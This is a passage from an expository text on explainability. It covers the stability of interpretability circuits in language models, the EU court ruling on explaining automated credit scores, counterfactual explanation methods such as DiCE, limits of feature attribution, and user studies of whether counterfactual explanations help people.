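The results also depend on the type and amount of corruption. When Méloux and colleagues added random noise to GPT-2 small's inputs instead of changing words, the circuits they found depended on the amount of noise, and the overlap between circuits varied most at a noise level of about 0.2. This need not be an error, since small and large disturbances may affect different components. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), replacing neurons' values with zero led to completely different conclusions about those neurons than replacing them with values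 from other prompts.

### Noise or several equally good circuits

Even with enough prompts to eliminate sampling noise, the prompts might not single out one circuit, because several could reproduce the behaviour equally well. This is called non-identifiability. For example, if two attention heads both carry the name "Anna" to the output and either is sufficient, there are two equally good small circuits. This is similar to the bank's two nearly identical income columns, except that the duplicate heads are inside one trained model.

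*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), by the same three researchers and a fourth, demonstrated this in a network small enough to check exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many circuits reproduced the network's behavior perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations.

Méloux and colleagues do not claim that their language-model results prove the same thing. For GPT-2 small, the Jaccard indices sometimes cluster around several values. The method may be returning one of a few distinct circuits, but a few edges close to the cut-off could produce the same pattern.

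Their comparison of settings is also ambiguous. For the task with years, five settings on the instruction-trained Llama model gave circuits of 10 to 23 edges, all with an error of 0.20. Several circuits may explain the behaviour equally well, or circuits this small may hardly affect the output, in which case the error mostly reflects the corrupted values on all the other edges. Computing the error of a circuit with no edges would help to decide between these explanations.

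A third possibility is that the model really uses different circuits for different prompts. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The prompts came from several sentence templates, which fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost nothing across groups. An average over both groups would then depend on how many prompts came from each, and adding prompts would not make it describe a single mechanism. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the task can be phrased in unlimited ways.

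The best evidence for interchangeable circuits comes from Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They had five models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, continue a repeated sequence of words, and varied only how common the words were. To find each circuit, they went through the model's edges one at a time and removed those whose removal hardly changed the output. The resulting 75 circuits looked different for common and rare words, but each worked broadly on the words used to find the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They also trained small models to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference, which shows that the tests can detect separate mechanisms.

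*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Mahale was interested in whether companies could use circuits in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, and ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small's task with two names. Of these, 7,561 gave a circuit. The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04. About 48% of the circuits placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers and 44% in the late ones. The circuits also seemed to do different things, because they were hardly more likely than chance to be right on the same prompts.

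That last result is weaker than it looks, because a third of the circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest were right about half the time, no better than guessing between the two names. We wouldn't expect two failed explanations to agree, so their disagreement is not evidence that two successful ones would differ. The figures still show how much freedom an analyst has. Even among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs identified different parts of the network, though the figure for random circuits was higher, at 38%.

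Whether a model has alternative circuits may also depend on the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of small groups of neurons in trained language models and found that alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

### A minimum for calling a circuit stable

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap datasets, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if that average exceeds 0.8. This standard is demanding, since two circuits of 20 edges must share at least 18 to meet it. In their experiment, only GPT-2 small's one-edge circuit met the standard.

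A circuit containing every edge would also pass, like the explainer that selects a whole image. The average also doesn't show how the circuits differ. If half the bootstrap datasets gave one circuit and half gave another with no edges in common, the average would be about 0.5, the same as for circuits that differ a little every time. Méloux and colleagues recommend also reporting the variation in circuit error, but showing which edges recur would be just as useful.

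The Jaccard index weights all edges equally, so it can miss a stable core of edges when the rest change. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of their results suggests that such a core exists. They found 330 circuits for GPT-2 small's task with years, using many combinations of settings, and only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. Four edges were in more than 80% of the circuits (their summary counts seven, but their list has four), while about half of the 464 were in fewer than 10%.

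Some uses of a circuit need only its core. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to compute steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal values to change its behaviour. In Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, the edges found from two samples of examples had a Jaccard index of 0.58 to 0.77, but the steering vectors were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction). The vectors average over many features, so changing a few edges has little effect on them.

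Méloux and colleagues tested only EAP and its variants, on tasks with simple rules and models of up to about a billion parameters. The two Llama models were less stable than GPT-2 small, so larger models may be worse, but two sizes from different families are not enough to establish a trend.

### Certified Circuits

Reporting instability does not remove it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee that each component's place in or out of a circuit survives a limited number of changes to the examples. Their procedure resembles stability selection and works with any method of finding circuits:

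1. Delete each example with probability $p$, independently of the others, and find a circuit from those that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component (a neuron or an edge) appears.
3. Keep components that appear in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, such as 95%. Exclude those that are absent equally often, and abstain on the rest, which also stay out of the circuit.

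The guarantee covers any $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples. With probability $p^r$, a run deletes all the examples involved in the changes, and then it cannot be affected by them. The changes can therefore alter a component's share of the runs by at most $1-p^r$. A component that started above $\tau$ still has a majority if $\tau-(1-p^r)\ge 1/2$, which gives

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor.$$

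With $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, the settings for photographs, $r$ is 1. Changing one photograph could lower a component's share from 95% to 55%. The component would keep its majority but no longer reach 95%, so a new run of the whole procedure would leave it out. Anani and colleagues claim that the certified circuit "provably remains unchanged", but they prove only that the majority does not flip.

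The guarantees reported for GPT-2 small cover 8 to 59 changes in a set of 100 prompts. These large numbers come from deleting 95% or 99% of the prompts in each run. At 99%, a run has one prompt left on average, and about 37% of runs should have none. No edge could then appear in 85% of the runs, the lowest threshold used, unless it was also counted as selected in the empty runs. The software presumably redraws empty runs or handles them some other way, but redrawing would violate the formula's assumption that prompts are deleted independently. This problem hardly affects the guarantees against eight or nine changes, which use 95% deletion.

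On three language tasks, the certified circuits matched the 100% accuracy of the best EAP-IG circuits with 58%, 38% and 75% fewer edges. They were still large. The one for sentences with two names kept about 13% of GPT-2 small's edges, or 4,200, which is far too many for a person to read. On a harder version of that task with distracting clauses added, certification raised accuracy from 85% to 91%.

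For circuits in image classifiers, Anani and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 56%, a relative gain from 0.60 to 0.94 on a set of photographs chosen to fool such networks. The full network's accuracy on those photographs was 0.07. A circuit that much more accurate than the network is not reproducing the network's behaviour, though it may be a better classifier. The test is also lenient because it runs each circuit only on pictures from its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would get a perfect score.

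The components that certification removes look less relevant. For digital watches, many of them responded to hands and wrists, while the ones it kept responded to watch faces and dials. A plain majority vote over the same 1,000 runs was less accurate, so the high threshold adds to the benefit of averaging. But near-duplicates can still split the vote, as they do in stability selection, so if two attention heads do the same job, certification may drop both.

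## A refused phone contract: what would have changed the decision

Even a perfectly stable explanation may not show a person what would have changed the decision. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The customer, known in the court papers as CK, wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result. The dispute went through several Austrian authorities and courts, then to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on what information she could demand in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

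CK relied on Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles a person subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information, but the company went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more than it already had. It had told her that it weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court decided that this explanation was not enough.

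That decision became final, but CK received nothing more. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, considered that Dun & Bradstreet had already complied. CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what the company should disclose. The expert said CK should receive the data used about her (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

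The Vienna court had particular reason to want such a check, because the information CK had received showed that her credit standing was very good, although the actual assessment had found her unable to afford 10 euros a month. The court asked the Court of Justice how much the company had to explain.

### What the Court held

On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice ruled that a person in CK's position can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain a result such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. The Court described this as a genuine right to an explanation, whose main purpose is to let people contest the decision. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain how it had arrived at the actual assessment as well as the favourable one.

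The company can't satisfy this duty by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. But it also can't use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse for giving no explanation.

The Court also wrote that the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to give CK a counterfactual explanation, telling her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), similarly states that such information "could in particular be appropriate". In the judgment, this sentence is in the reasoning, not the formal ruling, and it leaves the matter to the Vienna court, so a counterfactual explanation is allowed but not required. A counterfactual might also be insufficient by itself, because the Court said that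 people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. For example, "With a higher income you would have been accepted" does not show whether the company also used the applicant's address.

If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law excluded access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not permit such a general exclusion, because the interests have to be weighed in each case.

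The Court of Justice only interprets EU law, so the Vienna court still had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must tell CK. Meanwhile, the judgment had effects beyond this case. In March 2025 the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about the ruling. In September, the privacy organisation noyb (2025) posted a redacted decision about another automated score, the RiskIndicator. According to that decision, calculating the score and passing it on had violated a person's right not to be subject to a purely automated decision, and the company had failed to explain the logic involved.

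Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since limited who can use the right. It requires an actual automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and the possibility of such an effect is not enough. CK had been refused a contract, but someone who only knows that a company has scored him may not be able to find out how it did so.

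### Searching for the nearest acceptance

Companies had a method for producing such counterfactuals long before the judgment. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people a counterfactual for every automated decision, whether or not it was favourable or had significant effects. They thought the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, a view the Court of Justice later contradicted. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells him it would have offered the loan if his income had been £45,000. They wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change for next time, without requiring companies to explain the inner workings of their models.

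To find the counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues keep the trained model $f$ fixed and change the input. If $x$ is the original application, $x'$ the altered one and $y'$ the desired output, they solve

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x').$$

The first term is the prediction loss, which is large when the model's output for $x'$ is far from the desired one. The second is the distance between the two applications,

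$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, meaning the typical distance of people's values from the median. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if the feature varies widely in the population.

The search goes as follows:

1. Start from random values for $x'$ and a small $\lambda$.
2. Adjust $x'$ step by step to make the whole expression smaller.
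3. Increase $\lambda$, so that missing the desired output costs more, and adjust again. Stop when the output is close enough.
4. Repeat from other random starting points and keep the best result. The others can serve as alternative counterfactuals.

Consider an invented bank that scores applicants by

$$\text{score}=-3+0.05\times\text{income}+0.2\times\text{years in job}-0.8\times\text{missed payments},$$

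with income in thousands, and accepts anyone with a score of 0 or more. An applicant with an income of 40, two years in her job and one missed payment scores −1.4, so the bank refuses her.

Suppose the search may change only her income, a difference of 10 counts as one unit of distance, and the target is 0. When $\lambda$ is below about 0.7, the search leaves her income at 40, because any change would add more to the distance term than it would take off the prediction term. At $\lambda=10$ it suggests an income of 66, which gives a score of −0.1, and at $\lambda=100$ it suggests 67.8, which gives −0.01. The suggestion approaches 68 but never reaches it, so a bank that stopped the search here would promise her an acceptance even though her score would still be below the threshold. The bank should aim slightly above the threshold, or at least run the model on the final suggestion.

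### Three ways to be accepted

The applicant would be accepted if her income were 68 or if she had been in the job for nine years, with everything else unchanged. If she had no missed payments, her score would rise only to −0.6, but she would be accepted if her income were also 52. Which of these changes is nearest depends on how the bank scales the features. In the table, one unit of distance is two years in the job or one missed payment, and the unit for income is either 10 or 20.

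| Change | Distance, income unit 10 | Distance, income unit 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Income 68 | 2.8 | **1.4** |
| Nine years in job | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| No missed payments and income 52 | **2.2** | 1.6 |

The model, the applicant and the decision are the same in both columns, but the explanation would include her missed payment with the smaller unit and only her income with the larger one.

Such a difference could easily arise in practice. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, imagine two lenders with different training data. One lender's scaling makes a year in the job equivalent to $5,000 of income and the other's makes it equivalent to $10,000, the same two ratios as in the table. Neither ratio depends on how hard it would be for this applicant to earn more or to wait.

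The median absolute deviation does not always give a usable scale either. If more than half of the bank's applicants have no missed payments, the median and the median absolute deviation are both zero, and the formula would divide by zero. Someone at the bank would have to choose the scale for missed payments by hand.

The nearest acceptance depends on how the distance combines the differences between features, as well as on their scale. Wachter and colleagues add up absolute differences, which tends to concentrate the change in a few features. If the bank squared the differences before adding them, several small changes would add up to less than one large one. With the income unit at 10, the nearest acceptance would then have 3.2 years in the job, an income of 47.3 and no missed payments. This changes all three features and is harder to put in a letter.

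Wachter and colleagues found much larger effects in data on law students. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grades and law school entrance exam scores, then asked what changes to these inputs would give each student an average prediction. With unscaled squared differences and race limited to its two recorded values, one student's earlier grade average went from 3.7 to an impossible −1.6. With absolute differences scaled by the median absolute deviation, the same student's grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell from 48 to 32.4.

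A search can also return impossible values if it isn't restricted to possible ones. In the law school data, race was coded as 0 or 1, but the first searches returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. The invented bank would have the same problem. With the income unit at 10, changing the number of missed payments moves the score most per unit of distance, so an unrestricted search would return −0.75 missed payments for the applicant.

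### What feature scores leave out

The bank could instead send the applicant a feature attribution that compares her with the average applicant, who has an income of 50, four years in the job and 0.5 missed payments. Because the score is linear, each feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by her difference from the average. Income contributes −0.5, years in the job −0.4 and missed payments −0.4. Her score of −1.4 is the sum of these contributions and the average applicant's score of −0.1.

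The attribution correctly shows where she falls below the average, but not what change would be enough to get her accepted. If she raised her income to the average, she would still score −0.9. Even if she matched the average on all three features, the bank would refuse her, because it refuses the average applicant too.

American lenders may send something similar. US credit law requires them to give rejected applicants the principal reasons, usually no more than four. According to Barocas and colleagues, one officially suggested method is to find the factors on which the applicant's score falls furthest below the average of all applicants. The notice can say "length of residence" without saying how long would have been enough. Barocas and colleagues see value in such explanations because an applicant may deserve to know what counted most against her, even if she can't change it.

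If the bank also disclosed the averages, the applicant could work out the missing numbers. Her income is 10 thousand below average and contributes −0.5, so each extra thousand adds 0.05 points, and she needs another 28 thousand. This calculation works only because the score is linear. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that with more flexible models, an attribution may not even show whether a higher income would help or hurt.

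Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. A method is *complete* if the feature scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output over a set of comparison cases (the baseline). It is *linear* if each feature's score depends only on that feature's function whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

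Suppose two models score an applicant with an income of 40, using only her income, and the baseline is a single applicant with an income of 50. Model A's score rises steadily from −1.4 at an income of 40 to −0.9 at 50. Model B's score falls from −1.4 at 40 to −1.65 at 45, then rises to −0.9 at 50. Any complete and linear method must attribute −0.5 to income in both models, the difference between their outputs at 40 and 50. But a raise from 40 to 45 helps the applicant under model A and hurts her under model B.

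Now suppose she sees the −0.5 and concludes, with some probability $p$, that a raise would hurt. Under model B she is right with probability $p$, and under model A with probability $1-p$. No rule for reading the attribution can do better, because she sees the same number both times. In general,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

where specificity is her lowest chance of being right among all the models in which a raise helps, and sensitivity is her lowest chance among those in which it hurts. Someone who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would do just as well by this standard.

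The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around the person's value and that the baseline includes some values outside the range she is asking about. The set of possible models must also include functions that behave in either way near her and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this last condition, but linear models do not, so the theorem does not apply to the invented bank's score.

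The standard is demanding, because a single pair of models is enough to invalidate any reading of the attribution. The theorem doesn't show that trained credit models often behave like model B. Bilodeau and colleagues try to address this with a result about averages. For the models $ax^n-x$ at $x=1$, with $n$ at least 2 and $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, they state that the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time if the baseline average of $X^n$ lies between 1/2 and 1. This claim needs a further condition. For $n=2$, a baseline of one point just below 1 meets the stated requirement, but the sign is wrong less than 3% of the time. The result does hold if the baseline values also average zero.

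They also ran experiments on five tables of data, including credit approvals, and three sets of images. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and used each explanation method to predict whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

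Some of the poor performance probably comes from the experiment's rule for interpreting the scores, which was that a high attribution is a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. This rule fails even for the invented bank, where income contributes −0.5 because the applicant earns less than average, yet a raise would help her. If the baseline is the lowest value of each feature, no applicant is below it and the rule works for a linear model. Bilodeau and colleagues found that integrated gradients generally performed better with that baseline than with the average. A reader who knew whether she was above or below average could presumably have done better than the experiment suggests.

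Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to run the model directly on changed inputs, which is reliable but can take a lot of computation. For ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% probability, whether a 5% change in the feature values can move the output by more than 1%, assuming a limit on how fast the output can change. Detecting smaller effects would take more runs. The theorem doesn't apply to a counterfactual either, because the bank has actually run the model on the altered application. But she learns the result for only that one application. If the bank used model B and accepted her at an income of 68, the counterfactual would be true, but she would not learn from it that a small raise makes her score worse.

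### Several counterfactuals instead of one

Since no distance suits everyone, the bank could give the applicant several options and let her choose. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, developed a method for this called DiCE. It searches for $k$ counterfactuals $c_1,\dots,c_k$ at once by minimising

$$\frac1k\sum_i \mathrm{loss}\bigl(f(c_i),y\bigr)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_i d(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det K,\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+d(c_i,c_j)}.$$

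The first two terms resemble those of Wachter and colleagues. The third term uses a determinant to favour varied counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals a distance $D$ apart, the determinant is $1-1/(1+D)^2$, which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as $D$ grows.

Without the third term, the best answer would be to return the nearest counterfactual $k$ times. With it, the search may pass over near options for more varied ones. Suppose the invented bank wants to offer two of the three options, with the income unit at 10. DiCE averages the scaled differences over the features instead of adding them, and its default weights are $\lambda_1=0.5$ and $\lambda_2=1$. Leaving out the prediction loss, which is the same for all three options, the totals are:

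| Pair | Average distance from applicant | Determinant | Total (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 68; no missed payments and income 52 | 0.83 | 0.71 | −0.30 |
| Income 68; nine years in job | 1.05 | 0.90 | −0.37 |
| No missed payments and income 52; nine years in job | 0.95 | 0.88 | −0.41 |

DiCE would choose the last pair, which combines the nearest option with the furthest. An income of 68 is nearer than nine years in the job, but it is too similar to the option that already includes a higher income.

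DiCE also lets people rule out values, such as incomes above 200,000, or specify which features may change. Its loss becomes zero once an option passes the threshold by a fixed margin, so going further doesn't reduce the loss. To make the counterfactuals sparse, meaning that they change few features, Mothilal and colleagues modify them after the search.

Unlike LIME's approximations, a valid counterfactual is always truthful about the model, but the search does not always find one. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), 96% to 100% of DiCE's results were valid on three datasets about incomes and loans, but on hospital triage data the figure ranged from 68% to 99%. A bank can easily check whether a counterfactual is valid, so it should not send out an invalid one.

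DiCE remains a common starting point, and *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) builds on it by using expert knowledge of the subject. But even a varied set of counterfactuals gives only one type of reason. According to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), nearly all existing methods give sufficient reasons for a single case, while necessary reasons are a separate type. Each of the applicant's three options is sufficient for acceptance, but none is necessary, so a letter that lists only one could easily make her think that option is required.

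### Who gets to choose

The bank has a lot of freedom in deciding which options the applicant sees, and Barocas and colleagues worry that it may choose them in its own interest. A real lender sets an interest rate as well as accepting or refusing, so it must decide which loan the counterfactual should lead to, and it could choose the most profitable one. An applicant who would only accept a cheap loan might then be told how to get an expensive one, without realising that they could aim for a different loan.

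Even a well-meaning bank would have difficulty choosing the best option for the applicant. The choice depends on how much money, time and effort each change would take, which differs from person to person. Someone expecting a pay rise would want to know about income, while someone who needs a loan this week cannot wait seven years to reach nine years in the job. To choose well, the bank would need to know about her health, her family and her plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the bank would have to invade her privacy to give her more control over her life.

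Offering more options would leave the choice to her, but it could also reveal the model. In the invented case, three counterfactuals are enough to do so. The points (68, 2, 1), (40, 9, 1) and (52, 2, 0) lie on the decision boundary, and only one flat plane passes through all three. From them, anyone can work out the bank's complete rule for accepting and refusing people, including that a year in the job is worth 4 thousand in income and a missed payment cancels out 16 thousand. Copying a large neural network would take far more counterfactuals, but the bank might still object to sending out many of them because of trade secrecy. Under the judgment in CK's case, it would have to make that argument to an authority or a court, which could examine the model itself.

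### Plausible changes and features that cannot change

Some valid counterfactuals describe people who are unlikely to exist. Mothilal and colleagues give the example of advising someone to get a higher degree and become younger. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, call a counterfactual plausible if it looks like a real member of the desired group, such as borrowers who repaid their loans. They call it actionable if it respects practical limits, such as the fact that an applicant cannot become younger. Plausibility often conflicts with proximity, because the nearest accepted application is just across the decision boundary, while typical good borrowers may be much further away.

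Excluding impossible changes can hide discrimination, though it seems sensible if the aim is to give advice. Suppose the invented bank deducted another 1.4 points from everyone under 25. A 24-year-old with an income of 68, two years in her job and one missed payment would score −1.4, and the bank would refuse her only because of her age. If the search could not change age, she would be told that she needed to earn 96. This would be true, but she would think that her income was the problem.

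Wachter and colleagues let their search change race. For both black students among their five examples, the counterfactual changed the student's race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. But they point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended. The bank would therefore do better to run two searches, one with age fixed, to give advice, and one with age allowed to vary, to check the model.

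The expert's examples of CK's data were her date of birth, address and sex. She could realistically change only the address of these, so a counterfactual would probably have been poor advice for getting a phone contract. But it might have given her good grounds for contesting the refusal.

### Training the model to have better counterfactuals

All of these methods take the model as given. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that the model itself should be responsible for having plausible and actionable counterfactuals. In their method, counterfactual training, the computer searches for counterfactuals while it is still training the network and uses them to correct it. If $x'$ is a finished counterfactual for some class, $x^+$ a real example of that class, and $M(\cdot)$ the network's raw output for the class, the training minimises

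$$\text{classification loss}+\lambda_{\text{div}}\bigl[M(x')-M(x^+)\bigr]+\text{two further penalties}.$$

The term in brackets is large when the network gives the artificial example a higher output for the class than the real one. Reducing it trains the network to give high outputs to realistic inputs, so later searches should find realistic counterfactuals. One of the two further penalties trains the network to keep its answer when the input changes slightly, using unfinished counterfactuals that are still close to the original. The other keeps the raw outputs from becoming too large.

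For a protected feature such as age, the method copies the counterfactual's age into the real example before comparing the two. A difference in age is then not penalized, and the network has to become more realistic through the other features. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that this makes a linear classifier rely relatively less on the protected feature, provided that the features follow normal distributions, are uncorrelated within each class, and have the same spread in every class. At least one changeable feature must also help to distinguish the classes.

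They compared the method with ordinary training on nine datasets. The average distance between counterfactuals and real members of the desired class fell by about 16%. When some features were protected, the distance from the original input to a valid counterfactual fell by about 18% on average, but it rose by 18% for credit card defaults and by 35% for handwritten digits. They suggest that in those two datasets, protecting features reduced the distance by less than reaching plausible inputs increased it.

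The results for the two credit datasets do not fit the intended mechanism well:

| Dataset | Change in cost | Sensitivity to age, ordinary training | Sensitivity to age, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults | +18% | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Give Me Some Credit | −66% | 0.16 | 0.71 |

On the credit card default dataset, the network stopped relying on age, but acceptance became harder to reach. On Give Me Some Credit, acceptance became much easier to reach, although the network seemed to rely on age more than before. Reduced reliance on age therefore apparently doesn't explain the improvement in the second dataset.

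The sensitivity figures are uncertain because Altmeyer and colleagues measured them with integrated gradients, one of the methods covered by Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem.

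## Experiments on whether counterfactuals help people

A counterfactual can be valid and close to the original input yet teach the reader nothing, and researchers who design search methods seldom check whether theirs help people. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) reports that a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations found that only 21% tested with users at all, and about 7% tested the specific properties of the method they proposed.

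Existing tests measure different outcomes. Someone may learn to predict a model's answers without knowing how to get a better answer, or may get one by following a counterfactual's advice without understanding it. People may also trust a model that is wrong.

### Predicting the app's verdict

Warren and colleagues told 127 people that they would be testing SafeLimit, an app for checking whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app was a simulation that used the Widmark formula, a standard approximation, to estimate blood alcohol from five features: units of alcohol, body weight, duration of drinking, gender, and whether the person's stomach was full or empty.

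In the training phase, participants judged 40 people and saw the app's verdict after each judgement. A group of 41 also received a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with three units instead of four. Another 43 received a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank four units. The 43 in the control group read only that John was over the limit. All three groups then judged 40 new people without verdicts or explanations. Finally, they rated eight statements about their satisfaction with the explanations and eight about their trust in the app, each from 1 to 5.

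| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (8 to 40) | Trust (8 to 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The accuracy figures cover both phases, and guessing between "over" and "under" would give 50%. The counterfactual group did significantly better than the control group, which got no explanations, but only by about two correct answers in every 40. The causal group did not differ significantly from either group, so the experiment does not show that counterfactuals help more than causal explanations.

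The counterfactual group was significantly more satisfied and more trusting than the causal group, although its small lead in accuracy could be chance. One of the satisfaction statements was "From the explanation, I understand how the app works", so the scale partly measures how well people felt they understood. The control group received no real explanation, yet its ratings did not differ significantly from those of either other group. The accuracy results do not support the idea that causal explanations are worse than none, but a developer who collected only ratings might conclude that they are.

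The counterfactuals also contained more information. Each one gave the app's verdict on a slightly different version of John, so the counterfactual group saw 80 verdicts in training while the other groups saw 40. The group's advantage over the control group may come from the extra examples rather than the "if only" form. A control group that saw 80 plain verdicts would have tested this.

A later experiment with the same app fits that suspicion. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) removed the numbers from the explanations. A counterfactual explanation was that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more units, and a causal explanation was that she was under it because she drank few. The 177 participants rated the counterfactuals as more helpful, but the two kinds of explanation led to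 equally accurate predictions. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either kind helped.

Warren and colleagues also found that, regardless of which explanation they had received, people improved between the phases when judging by gender or stomach, which have two values each, but not when judging by units, weight or duration. Weight took 36 different values in the materials and duration took 60, which may be too many to keep track of. This result is discouraging for credit, where many important features, such as income, are numbers.

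### Deciding for oneself

Celar and Byrne then asked 173 other people to imagine that each new case described themselves and to say whether they would be prepared to drive. Half had an unfamiliar version instead, in which an app decided whether a chemical was safe to handle. This time people's decisions matched the app's more often when they were given counterfactuals than when they were given causal explanations.

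Counterfactuals led to better decisions in cases that the app classified as safe, and causal explanations did so in cases it classified as unsafe. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation is more effective when it mentions the bad outcome. A counterfactual mentions it when the person is under the limit, because it describes how they would have been over it.

Judging by the midpoints of the reported confidence intervals, people who had seen counterfactuals were about 15 percentage points more likely to go ahead when it was safe, but also about 8 points more likely when it was not. Much of the effect could therefore be a greater willingness to go ahead, with only a modest improvement in telling safe cases from unsafe ones. For a drink-driving app, that would be a bad tradeoff, even though average agreement with the app went up.

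### Nearest or plausible changes in a game

A refused applicant has to change something and try again, which is a different task from predicting verdicts or making a yes-or-no decision. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, studied repeated attempts with a game called the Alien Zoo. Players feed a pack of aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants. A decision tree converts the choice into a growth factor between 0 and 2, and the game multiplies the size of the pack by it. Players aren't told that more of plant 2 helps only if they also pick either one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5.

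After every two of the 12 rounds, players saw what they could have fed the aliens for a better result. One group saw the smallest such change, while the other saw "plausible" counterfactuals, which had to be cases from the model's training data. Kuhl and colleagues expected the plausible ones to work better, because they would show players what the real data look like.

They found the opposite. After exclusions, mostly for careless answers, 74 of the 100 players remained. The 40 who saw the nearest counterfactuals had significantly larger packs in the last two rounds than the 34 who saw plausible ones, but the difference averaged over all rounds was not significant. The groups also did not differ significantly in speed, in their ratings of the explanations, or in how well they could name the plants that mattered. The group that saw the nearest counterfactuals identified 2.85 of the five plants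 correctly, hardly better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and the other group identified 3.21.

Pack size is an unreliable measure of learning because the growth factors multiply. Starting from ten aliens, a player whose pack grows by a factor of 1.2 every round ends with 89, while one whose pack grows by a factor of 1.1 ends with 31. The gap widens every round even though neither player has learned anything. The late difference in the experiment could therefore reflect a small, steady advantage from the start.

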